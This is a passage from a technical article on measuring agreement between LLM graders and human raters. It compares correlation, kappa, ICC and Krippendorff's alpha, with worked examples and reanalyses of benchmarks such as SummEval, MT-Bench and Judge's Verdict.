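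Leaving out ties can favor a grader that ranks translations a person scored equally. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, a person scores six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic grader scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Gamma is 0.78 for the first grader, which swaps the last two translations, and a perfect 1 for the second, which ranks the four that the person tied. Tau-b is nearly the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose using the share of pairs that a grader either orders correctly or correctly ties, which is 0.93 for the first grader and 0.60 for the second.

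Which result is fairer depends on what the person's ties mean. The second grader is wrong to rank the four translations if they were all free of errors, but it may have found real differences if the person's scale was too coarse to show them. The choice can matter a lot because LLM graders tend to produce many ties. In one of the translation datasets that Deutsch and colleagues studied, a grader based on GPT-4 tied 70% of the pairs, while two conventional metrics with decimal scores tied about 1%.

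If a grader gives every answer the same score, every pair is a tie. Rho, tau-b and Pearson's r are then undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero. In the German law exam study, Nagl and colleagues could not calculate r for some of the rubric's criteria because the LLM had given all 15 LLM-written solutions the same score.

Software often returns a blank in such cases, and a researcher who averages correlations over groups may drop the blanks without noticing. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can inflate the average. They rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands, so that all the translations of some sentences received the same score. Those sentences, often the hard ones, dropped out of the average, and the metric's reported correlation rose substantially. Reports of average correlations should therefore include the number of groups that had no value.

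### Correlations as cosines

Rho, like Pearson's r, is a cosine between two lists after subtracting each grader's average, but the lists contain ranks instead of scores.

Tau-b is also a cosine, between two lists with one entry per pair of essays. The entry is 1 if the grader scored the later essay higher, −1 if lower and 0 if equal. Hardy and Kim (2026) write tau in this form in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. For the six essays, each list has 15 entries. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 8 − 1 = 7. The person's list has 13 nonzero entries and the LLM's has 11, so their lengths as vectors are √13 and √11. The cosine is 7/(√13 × √11) = 0.59, the value calculated above. The entries don't need centring, because they would average 0 if each pair were counted in both directions.

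Pearson's r and Spearman's rho use lists with one entry per essay, and Kendall's tau-b uses lists with one entry per pair of essays. All three therefore depend on which essay received which grade, unlike the cosine similarity between grade histograms. If one grader's grades are randomly shuffled among the essays, each coefficient averages 0 over many shuffles.

### What rank correlation misses

Suppose a person gives half of a set of essays a 1 and the other half a 2, and an LLM gives the first half a 4 and the second half a 5. The order is the same, so rho, tau-b and r are all 1, although every LLM grade is three points too high. The histogram cosine reflects the error in this case: it is 0 because the two histograms have no score in common.

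Milder offsets are common in real data. Nagl and colleagues had five more LLMs regrade the law exam solutions of 12 AI systems. The new graders ranked the systems much as the main grader did, with rhos between 0.92 and 0.97. But the main grader passed 62% of the solutions, while the others passed between 58% and 88%. The grader that passed 88% had a rho of 0.92.

Subtracting a grader's average offset from its scores can help, but it works only if the offset is about the same for all solutions. Nagl and colleagues measured each LLM's offset against the human reviewers and corrected for it. The most lenient grader's pass rate fell from 88% to 58%, which was closer to the main grader's 62%. Another grader's pass rate fell from 74% to 46%, which was further from 62% than before.

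Several studies therefore require more than a high correlation. In *Judge's Verdict*, 36 of 54 LLM graders had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those 36 passed a test based on Cohen's kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found correlations between LLM and expert grades of 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 medical studies, with a median of 0.69, and advises reading correlation and agreement separately.

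### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares exact agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two graders' shares of essays at each score, summed over all scores. For the six essays, chance agreement is 11/36 and observed agreement is 3/6, so kappa is 0.28. A negative kappa means that agreement is worse than chance.

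The correction for chance can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM graders on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers to compare in pairs, and found that exact agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51, which by the formula above implies chance agreement of about 69%. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the three possible verdicts (A wins, B wins or a tie) as balanced, since equally common verdicts would give 33%. Reporting chance agreement next to kappa would let readers check such figures.

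Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so if the person gave a 5, a 4 from the LLM is penalized as much as a 1. Weighted kappa gives larger differences more weight. With linear weights, a three-point difference counts three times as much as a one-point difference, and with quadratic weights it counts nine times as much. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) notes that linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of the plain kappas obtained by cutting the scale in two at each possible pass mark. Essay scoring mostly uses quadratic weights.

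### The three parts of quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa compares two averages:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) ÷ (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Let h be the human scores, m the LLM's scores, and d the difference between their averages. Expanding the square gives

average squared difference = Var(h) + Var(m) + d² − 2 Cov(h, m)

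Random pairing makes the expected covariance zero and leaves the other terms as they are, so the denominator is Var(h) + Var(m) + d². Substituting both gives

weighted kappa = 2 Cov(h, m) ÷ (Var(h) + Var(m) + d²)

Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derived an equivalent formula because the usual definition, with its tables of weights, made the statistic hard to understand. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, sₕ and sₘ, so weighted kappa splits into three factors:

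weighted kappa = r × [2sₕsₘ ÷ (sₕ² + sₘ²)] × [(sₕ² + sₘ²) ÷ (sₕ² + sₘ² + d²)]

The first factor, r, measures association. The second measures how well the spreads match and is 1 when the standard deviations are equal. The third measures the offset between the averages and is 1 when they are equal. Neither the second nor the third can exceed 1, so weighted kappa is never further from 0 than r is.

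| Case | Association (r) | Spread | Offset | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six essays | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Ones and twos become fours and fives | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Every score moves halfway to the average | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Same histogram, unrelated pairing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same symmetrical histogram, reversed pairing | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The spread and offset factors depend only on the two histograms. If the histograms are identical, both factors are 1 and weighted kappa equals r. Identical histograms therefore rule out two of the three reasons weighted kappa can be below 1, but r can still be low.

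A constant offset lowers weighted kappa more when the scores vary less. If the person's scores follow the 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 pattern, their variance is 1.2. An LLM that scores everything one point higher than the person (on a scale with room for a 6) then has a weighted kappa of 0.71, even though the two never agree exactly. If the person gives only ones and twos in equal numbers, the variance is 0.25 and the same offset lowers weighted kappa to 0.33.

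Weighted kappa can also rise while the errors grow. Suppose r is 0.5, the LLM and the person have the same average score, and the person's scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the LLM's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, weighted kappa is 0.40 and the average squared error is 0.75. If the LLM's standard deviation increases to 1 and r stays the same, weighted kappa rises to 0.50, but the average squared error also rises, to 1.00.

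This happened when Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three LLMs to predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines. Weighted kappa rose in 23 of their 24 comparisons between prompts. In eight of those 23, the average squared error also rose, so the gain in kappa came from changes in the spread and average of the predictions.

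In the same data, weighted kappa and average error rank the three LLMs differently on whether vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest kappa, 0.32, but also the largest average error, 0.97 points on a five-point scale. A simple statistical model with the same information about each person had a similar kappa and an average error of 0.70. Claude's predictions varied more than the real answers and were on average about half a point too sceptical.

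Tuning a grader to maximise weighted kappa is likely to produce this trade-off. Vaughn and Justice proved that, for a linear model, the predictions with the highest weighted kappa are the least-squares predictions stretched until they vary as much as the human scores. Stretching makes the score distribution more realistic but increases the squared error.

### Intraclass correlation, Krippendorff's alpha and mean absolute error

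The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into parts. Some of it comes from real differences between items, some from graders who are stricter or more lenient than others, and the rest from everything else. The version for absolute agreement is

ICC = item variance ÷ (item variance + grader variance + residual variance)

The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the grader variance, so it ignores constant offsets between graders. If one grader scores every item three points higher than the other, turning ones and twos into fours and fives, the consistency version is 1 and the absolute version is about 0.05. If a paper reports "an ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether a constant offset would lower it. For two graders and many items, the absolute version nearly equals quadratic weighted kappa.

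An ICC can describe the reliability of a single grader's scores or of the average of several graders' scores. The three blind reviewers in the law exam study had an ICC of 0.63 individually and 0.84 when their scores were averaged. The first figure is relevant if the LLM is to replace a single reviewer, while the second describes the reliability of the scores that Nagl and colleagues compared the LLM with.

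Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement). It works with any number of graders and with missing scores, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. He and colleagues used the ordinal version, which treats only the order of the scores as meaningful. The interval version uses squared differences, as quadratic weighted kappa does.

Alpha and kappa calculate chance disagreement differently. Kappa keeps the two graders' score distributions separate, while alpha pools all the scores and draws random pairs from the pool. A constant offset between graders therefore lowers alpha more than kappa. If one grader gives equal numbers of ones and twos, and the other scores the same items three points higher, the average squared difference between paired scores is 9. Two random scores from the pool have an average squared difference of 5, so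 alpha is 1 − 9/5, or −0.80, even though both graders rank the items in the same order.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between paired scores, in points on the grading scale. It is defined even when a grader gives every answer the same score. It doesn't correct for chance, so it needs a baseline. On the 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 pattern, a grader that always gives a 3 has an MAE of 0.8 points, while one that assigns the same set of scores as the human in random order has a worse MAE of 1.2.

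| Statistic | The six essays | Ones and twos become fours and fives |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram cosine | 0.93 | 0 |
| Exact agreement | 50% | 0% |
| Pearson's r | 0.70 | 1 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.64 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.59 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.69 | −0.80 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.5 points | 3 points |

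The coefficients for the six essays range from 0.28 to 0.71, so a threshold such as 0.70 means little unless it applies to a particular statistic.

A coefficient of 0 doesn't prove that two graders' scores are unrelated. *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) discusses this limitation for weighted kappa. Suppose a person gives equal numbers of ones, threes and fives, and an LLM gives a 4 to every essay the person scored 3 and a 2 to all the others. The LLM's scores depend entirely on the person's, but r, rho and weighted kappa are all 0. A cross-table of the two sets of scores would show the pattern.

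### Range restriction

Correlations fall when the items are more alike, even if the graders are just as accurate as before. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives a formula for the highest correlation that a perfect grader could have with the average of several human ratings:

highest r = √(quality variance ÷ (quality variance + rating noise ÷ number of ratings))

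Quality variance is the variance in the essays' true quality, and rating noise is the variance of one person's random errors. Suppose the rating noise is 0.5 and one person rates each essay. If the quality variance is 1, a perfect grader would have a correlation of 0.82 with that person's ratings. If the researcher validates the grader only on shortlisted essays, whose quality variance is 0.25, the highest possible correlation drops to 0.58. Averaging three ratings of each shortlisted essay raises it to 0.77.

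The MAE doesn't change in this example, because the rating errors are the same size among the shortlisted essays. A researcher who finds a low correlation and a small MAE should check the spread of the human scores before concluding that the grader is poor. Correlations from two datasets also aren't directly comparable, since an LLM may have a higher correlation on one only because its essays vary more in quality.

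Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the ceiling from the individual human ratings and recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. The paper applies the method to an automatic grader of speech quality. Across all 2,500 recordings, the grader's correlation with people was 0.87 and the ceiling was 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.62 on recordings without distortion, where the ceiling was 0.82, and to 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.70. The lower ceilings account for some of the drop, but the grader was also further below the ceiling in both groups than across all recordings.

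### Unreliable human scores

Random rater error lowers correlations. The standard correction for attenuation, as this effect is called, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the human scores' reliability, which is the correlation expected between these scores and a second set from similar raters. In the law exam study, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.84, so the highest correlation an LLM could be expected to reach with that average was about 0.92. Dividing the LLM's observed correlation of 0.76 by 0.92 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.83 with the reviewers' shared judgement. A report should give both figures, since the corrected one is an estimate that assumes the reviewers' errors are independent.

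The correction also assumes that the raters judged the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested this on SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. Across the four qualities, an LLM grader's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

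The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, and their average had a reliability of about 0.83, so noise doesn't explain the gap and the correction would barely change the result. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the LLM's ratings did. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The crowdworkers may have been rating the articles instead of the summaries, though Narayanan does not identify the cause. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also saw one another's scores before a second round of rating.

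The final goal may be to predict an outcome such as pupils' learning, rather than to agree with experts. Hardy and Kim had 16 LLMs rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and used tau to compare the LLMs' ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The LLMs that ordered the lessons more like the observers did not predict learning any better, and some predicted it worse.

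### Confidence intervals with 40 essays

Validation sets are often small, and a correlation from a small sample is imprecise. Suppose rho is 0.60 on 40 essays. A common method first applies Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + rho) ÷ (1 − rho)), which makes the sampling distribution more symmetrical. Here z is 0.693, and its approximate standard error is √((1 + rho²/2) ÷ (n − 3)) = √(1.18 ÷ 37), or 0.179. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z from 0.343 to 1.043, and reversing the transformation gives a 95% interval for rho of 0.33 to 0.78.

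Forty essays are too few to distinguish an LLM with a rho of 0.33, which would be a poor substitute for a person on most tasks, from one with a rho of 0.78, which might be excellent. The researcher would need around 190 essays to narrow the confidence interval to about 0.10 on either side.

In the law exam data, the LLM's correlation was 0.76 on the 30 solutions that people wrote, with or without AI, and 0.64 on the 15 that LLMs wrote. The same method gives approximate intervals for Pearson's r of 0.55 to 0.88 and 0.19 to 0.87, so these data don't show whether the LLM is worse at grading solutions by other LLMs.

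These intervals are rough. Pohle and colleagues point out that the usual standard errors for rho are inaccurate and that formulas for continuous data don't apply to data with ties. They derive estimates that allow for ties and provide software. The bootstrap is another option, but in simulations with count data, *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) found that bootstrap intervals for rho came close to their stated 95% coverage only with about 50 items or more.

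The better way to compare two LLMs that grade the same essays is to calculate the difference between their correlations with the human grades in each bootstrap sample, then build a confidence interval from those differences. Hard essays affect both LLMs, and taking the difference cancels out much of this shared variation. If the LLMs' separate confidence intervals overlap, that doesn't show that they are equally good.

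### A permutation test that shuffles the pairing

A permutation test checks whether a grader that ignored the essays could plausibly have produced the LLM's rho. The researcher keeps the human scores in place, shuffles the LLM's scores among the essays and recalculates rho, repeating this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a rho at least as high as the real one. Unlike the permutation test for histograms, this one breaks up the pairs of human and LLM scores and leaves both histograms unchanged.

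The LLM gave the six essays three threes, two fours and a five, and there are 60 ways to distribute these grades among the essays. Seven of them give a rho of 0.64 or more, so the p-value is 7/60, or 0.12, and a rho of 0.64 could easily be due to chance. With 40 essays, only about 5% of random shuffles of the grades would reach a rho of 0.26, and fewer than one in 10,000 would reach 0.60.

The permutation test needs no special formula for ties, because each shuffle keeps the same number of them. Standard tests of rho often assume no ties. *Completing and studentising Spearman's correlation in the presence of ties* (2025) offers a formula-based alternative to shuffling that has the correct error rate in large samples with ties.

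If the essays come from several topics, the researcher should shuffle scores only within each topic. Otherwise an LLM could pass by recognising which topics produced better essays, without being able to tell a good essay from a bad one on the same topic.

A small p-value shows only that the LLM did better than a grader that ignores the essays. On 1,600 independent items, a correlation of 0.07 would be statistically significant, but an LLM with that correlation would be useless for most grading purposes. The researcher still needs the size of the correlation, its confidence interval and the correlation between human graders.

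## Tests on benchmarks with published human ratings

Some public benchmarks include human ratings of every item, so researchers can test an LLM grader without recruiting raters. One of the best known is SummEval (2021), the set of 1,600 news summaries mentioned earlier. Sixteen older models wrote the summaries from 100 articles. Three experts who had published papers on summarization rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (whether it matches the facts in the article), fluency and relevance.

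### Histograms and correlations on SummEval

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* tested six LLMs from 2024 on SummEval and published their score histograms and their correlations with the experts. It doesn't report cosine similarities between histograms, so those below are new calculations from its histograms, which are rounded to whole percentages.

For consistency, the experts' majority scores were 2% ones, 7% twos, 2% threes, almost no fours and 89% fives. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave 2% threes, 1% fours and 97% fives. The cosine is

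(0.02 × 0.02 + 0.89 × 0.97) ÷ (0.893 × 0.970) = 0.997

A baseline grader that always gives a 5 reaches a cosine similarity of 0.996, and the difference is within rounding error. The table lists the cosines for consistency and coherence alongside the average Pearson correlation (r) with the experts.

| Grader | Consistency: cosine | Consistency: r | Coherence: cosine | Coherence: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
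| Mistral 7B | 0.997 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Always the experts' most common score | 0.996 | undefined | 0.71 | undefined |
| Every score equally often, at random | 0.50 | about 0 | 0.89 | about 0 |

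On consistency, Mistral has by far the highest cosine of the six LLMs and by far the lowest correlation. The experts rated about 176 summaries below 5 and Mistral only about 48, so Mistral must have given a 5 to at least 128 or so of the summaries in which the experts found a fault. The experts' lopsided ratings alone don't explain Mistral's low correlation, because the other five LLMs reached correlations of 0.52 to 0.62 on the same summaries.

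Mistral's exact agreement with the experts' majority scores is also high. Given the two histograms, it must be between 86% and 91%, but unrelated scores with the same histograms would agree 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa can therefore be at most 0.34.

Gemini 1.5 Pro shows the opposite pattern. It gave 59% of the summaries a 4, a score the experts almost never used, so it could match them on at most 27%. Yet its correlation of 0.59 was the second highest. Changing all its 4s to 5s would raise its cosine from 0.29 to 0.98. Its cosine is low because it used the top two scores differently from the experts, which is easy to correct, whereas relabelling Mistral's scores could not recover the faults it missed.

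The Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the scores into account, is also lower here for the less informative graders: 0.28 points for Mistral and 0.33 for the grader that always gives a 5, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The experts' coherence scores were much more spread out, with 5% ones, 14% twos, 36% threes, 20% fours and 25% fives. As a result, a grader that uses every score equally often has a cosine of 0.89, higher than every LLM except Llama 3.1. GPT-4o correlated best with the experts but had a lower cosine than this baseline, partly because it never gave a 5.

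For relevance, cosine similarity and correlation mostly agreed. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini had the highest cosines, 0.96 and 0.88, and the highest correlations. For fluency, GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.43, but a cosine of 0.13, while Mistral had the highest cosine, 0.55, and the lowest correlation, 0.16.

A researcher who picked the LLM with the highest cosine would have chosen well for relevance and badly for consistency and fluency. Spearman's rho between the six LLMs' cosines and their correlations is 0.75 for relevance, 0.31 for coherence, −0.26 for fluency and −0.71 for consistency, with an average of about 0. The two negative values are for fluency and consistency, where nearly 90% of the experts' ratings for each were fives. Six LLMs are too few for precise estimates, but these results give no reason to substitute the cosine for the correlation.

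Mistral was also the only LLM to pass the paper's consistency test, which an LLM passes if it matches the other experts about as well as a held-out expert does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* presents this as a kind of alignment that correlations miss. Such alignment is useful for estimating the average score of all the summaries, where Mistral's 4.95 is closer to the experts' 4.67 than Gemini 1.5 Pro's 3.86 is. But a grader that always gives a 5 would also come close, and its average would stay at 5 even if the next batch of summaries were full of errors. The paper acknowledges that such a grader would pass its test, and proposes giving more weight to summaries with rarer expert scores.

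*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which also uses SummEval, tries to account for LLMs that use only part of a scale. It estimates each item's underlying quality from a grader's scores, then compares those estimates instead of the raw scores. But it measures human alignment by the Wasserstein distance between the LLM and human estimates, and that distance still doesn't depend on which summary received which estimate.

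### The effect of example ratings

LLMs can learn the shape of the human histogram from very few examples. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* added four rated examples to the prompts of the two Gemini and two GPT models. The models' cosines rose from between 0.29 and 0.69 to between 0.96 and 0.99 for consistency, and from about 0.1 to at least 0.90 for fluency. But GPT-4o mini's cosine for coherence fell from 0.86 to 0.73.

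The correlations also rose, from between 0.42 and 0.52 to between 0.57 and 0.60. But these correlations pool all four qualities, and the experts' average scores differed a lot by quality: 3.46 for coherence, 3.79 for relevance, 4.67 for consistency and 4.76 for fluency. A baseline grader that ignored the summaries and gave each quality its average score would have a pooled correlation of about 0.51 with the experts' majority scores. On the full data, without examples, only GPT-4o beat this baseline, at 0.54.

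An LLM could therefore raise its pooled correlation just by learning that fluency scores are usually high. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average fluency score rose from 3.1 to 4.6 when the prompt included the examples. The model may also have become better at telling good summaries from bad ones, but the pooled correlation can't separate the two effects. Correlations calculated within each quality could separate them, but the paper reports those only for the prompts without examples.

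### Three grading scales and six benchmarks

Pooling has a similar effect in the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which twelve students and six LLMs scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Some items had fairly clear answers, as when rating how similar two sentences are (STS-B) or how toxic a statement is (ToxiGen). Others called for more judgement, such as rating the quality of a summary (SummEval) or of a chatbot's answer (MT-Bench). Each rater scored every item on all three scales, in random order, and could give fractional scores.

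Over all 150 items, the average ratings of the twelve students and of the six LLMs each had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.96 on every scale. Agreement between the two averages was lower, at 0.81 to 0.85. The results also varied widely between benchmarks, as the next table shows for the 0 to 5 scale. The reliabilities and the agreement are intraclass correlations, and the last column is the average difference between the human and LLM averages as a share of the scale.

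| Benchmark | Reliability, 12 people | Reliability, 6 LLMs | Human-LLM agreement | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 10% |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 10% |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 13% |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10% |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 16% |
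| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 9% |

Li and colleagues call the LLMs' high pooled figure a "reliability illusion" because the benchmarks with clearer answers dominate it. On SummEval, the LLMs agreed poorly with one another and with the students.

These reliabilities are for averages, which favors the group of twelve raters over the group of six. A standard formula converts them to the reliability of a single rater. On SummEval, that is about 0.53 for one student and 0.18 for one LLM. The gap is smaller on MT-Bench, at 0.43 and 0.22. Over all 150 items, a single LLM is more reliable than a single student, at 0.74 against 0.65, so the pooled result would mislead a researcher who wants to grade summaries.

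In the last two columns of the table, the human and LLM averages were closest on MT-Bench, where agreement was lowest, and further apart on ToxiGen, where agreement was high. The likely reason is range restriction, since the MT-Bench answers were more alike in quality.

Overall, human-LLM agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, but this didn't hold for every benchmark. Agreement was highest on the 0 to 100 scale for STS-B and on the 0 to 10 scale for MT-Bench. On SummEval, it was 0.58 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.46 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.57 on the 0 to 100 scale. With 25 items, the 95% interval around 0.58 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.79, so the results for single benchmarks are too imprecise to show which scale is best.

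The weak overall result for the 0 to 10 scale may also be due more to the students than to the LLMs. The six men agreed less with one another on that scale (0.84) than on the 0 to 5 scale (0.90), and their agreement with the LLMs was also lower (0.75, compared with 0.84). The six women agreed with one another equally on both scales, and their agreement with the LLMs fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. Another group of twelve students might not show the same drop.

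The choice of LLM made a larger difference than the choice of scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with the average student was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Mistral 7B. Averaging the scores of all six LLMs gave an agreement of 0.85, higher than that of any single LLM. Mistral's scores for the same MT-Bench answers were also less consistent across the three scales, with an intraclass correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.87 for Llama 3.3.

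### Exact match and kappa for 21 graders

*Reliability without Validity* is a much larger comparison, with about 541,000 judgements by 21 LLMs, including leading models from early 2026. The LLMs chose the better of two answers instead of giving scores. The comparison used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, where human experts chose the answer they preferred or called a tie; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

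| Benchmark | Comparisons | Range of kappa | Average gap between exact match and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

The paper attributes the gaps between exact match and kappa to chance agreement. This explanation fits RewardBench, where the preferred answer was equally likely to come first or second, so chance agreement is about 50%. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 95.6% gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

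It doesn't work for MT-Bench. As noted earlier, the kappas there are too low for balanced verdicts, which would give Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.77 instead of 0.51. This is probably because exact match leaves out comparisons that the human experts called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them. An LLM that rarely calls a tie would then lose many points on kappa but none on exact match. If so, most of the 39-point gap comes from the treatment of ties, and the paper's warning that exact match overstates agreement by 33 to 41 points applies only to this way of calculating agreement. Its advice to report kappa as well is still sound, provided that both statistics use the same items.

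The ranking of the LLMs depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 was 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Spearman's rho between the published rankings is 0.89 for JudgeBench and RewardBench, but about 0.50 for MT-Bench and either of the others.

The LLMs rank differently on MT-Bench partly because their results there are so close. Those in 5th to 17th place differ by only 0.035 in kappa, and the standard error of each kappa is probably around 0.015, so chance could easily reorder them. MT-Bench also measures which answer people prefer, which may not be the most correct one. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an LLM will do well at another kind of grading, although Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three benchmarks.

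The paper also checked whether each LLM gave the same verdict when asked again. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 between repeated runs. But when the two answers were swapped, it changed its verdict in 19% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal this position bias, because the answers stay in the same order.

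The researchers turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that normally use it, so those models might do better in ordinary use.

### A correlation test followed by a kappa test

*Judge's Verdict* aimed to show that a high correlation between LLM and human scores isn't enough to establish that they agree. It used 1,994 answers from systems that look up documents before responding. 54 LLMs compared these answers with reference answers, and three trained experts scored the same answers 0, 0.5 or 1. Each LLM scored every answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped, and its final score was the average of the two.

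Thirty-six of the LLMs reached the required Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the average expert score, and 27 of those also passed the kappa test. An LLM failed that test if its average kappa with the experts was more than one standard deviation below the experts' average kappa with one another. GPT-5 Chat was among the nine that failed. Its correlation was 0.81, but its kappa was 0.72, compared with a kappa of 0.80 between experts.

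To explain the need for kappa, the paper describes a hypothetical LLM that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. None of the 54 LLMs resembles it. The lowest correlation among the 27 that passed both tests was 0.826 and the highest among those that failed was 0.823, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have picked the same 27 without a kappa test.

This doesn't make kappa redundant in general. With three possible scores and a reference answer to check against, the LLMs had little room to be consistently strict or lenient. On the German law exams, with 100 points and no equally clear standard, graders with very similar rankings had very different pass rates.

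The kappa test also has no fixed cutoff, because the average and the standard deviation are recalculated for each LLM, from only three experts. The paper's text gives a range of 0.781 to 0.816 for the LLMs that passed, but its full results include passes as low as 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754. The number of passes depends on the limit too, which was one standard deviation. 18 LLMs would have passed with a limit of half a standard deviation, and 33 with a limit of 1.96.

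Four LLMs agreed with the experts at a level above the range considered typical for a human. *Judge's Verdict* calls these LLMs "super-consistent" and leaves open whether they are more reliable than individual experts or miss subtleties that experts reasonably disagree about. Their kappas were between 0.804 and 0.813, barely above the human average of 0.801, so the difference may be too small to need either explanation.

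### What benchmark results leave open

The items in these benchmarks are often old. SummEval's summaries date from 2021 or earlier, and an LLM that can spot their mistakes may miss subtler ones in current models' writing. The results may also understate how well current LLMs grade, since the LLMs with low correlations in the 2024 test have much stronger successors. The scores and rankings of those six models are therefore of little use in judging a grader someone would choose today. The mismatch between cosine and correlation is less likely to become outdated, because it follows mathematically whenever most items get the same score.

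Lopsided ratings also limit what a benchmark can test. In SummEval, 88% of summaries have a fluency rating of five, so only about 190 of the 1,600 can be used to test whether a grader recognises poor writing. The summaries also aren't fully independent, because they all come from the same 100 articles. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole articles, with all 16 summaries of each.

An LLM may also have seen the benchmark during training. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* names SummEval and MT-Bench as likely cases, because both are public and researchers often use them to test LLM graders. An LLM that had memorised some of the human ratings would agree with people more closely on the benchmark than on new material. None of the six LLMs had a correlation above 0.62 with the experts on any of SummEval's four qualities, which suggests that they weren't just repeating the experts'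 scores. Partial memory could still have helped them. An LLM is less likely to have seen another of the paper's datasets, ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, because it is available only on request.

A researcher can avoid the problem by having people rate new items from the material the LLM will grade. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* found that 50 to 100 items with at least three raters were usually enough for its own test. On a task where 89% of scores are fives, though, 100 randomly chosen items would include only about 11 with a lower score. It would be better to add extra items that are likely to be poor and report their results separately.

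## Studies of essays, grant proposals and research papers

Grant funders rarely publish rejected proposals or reviewers' scores, so these are unlikely to be in an LLM's training data, whereas SummEval may be. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, by Mike Thelwall and colleagues, used 2,267 proposals from four British funding calls in 2023. Two calls came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). The researchers ran six small and medium-sized LLMs inside a secure system with no internet access.

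### Grant proposals

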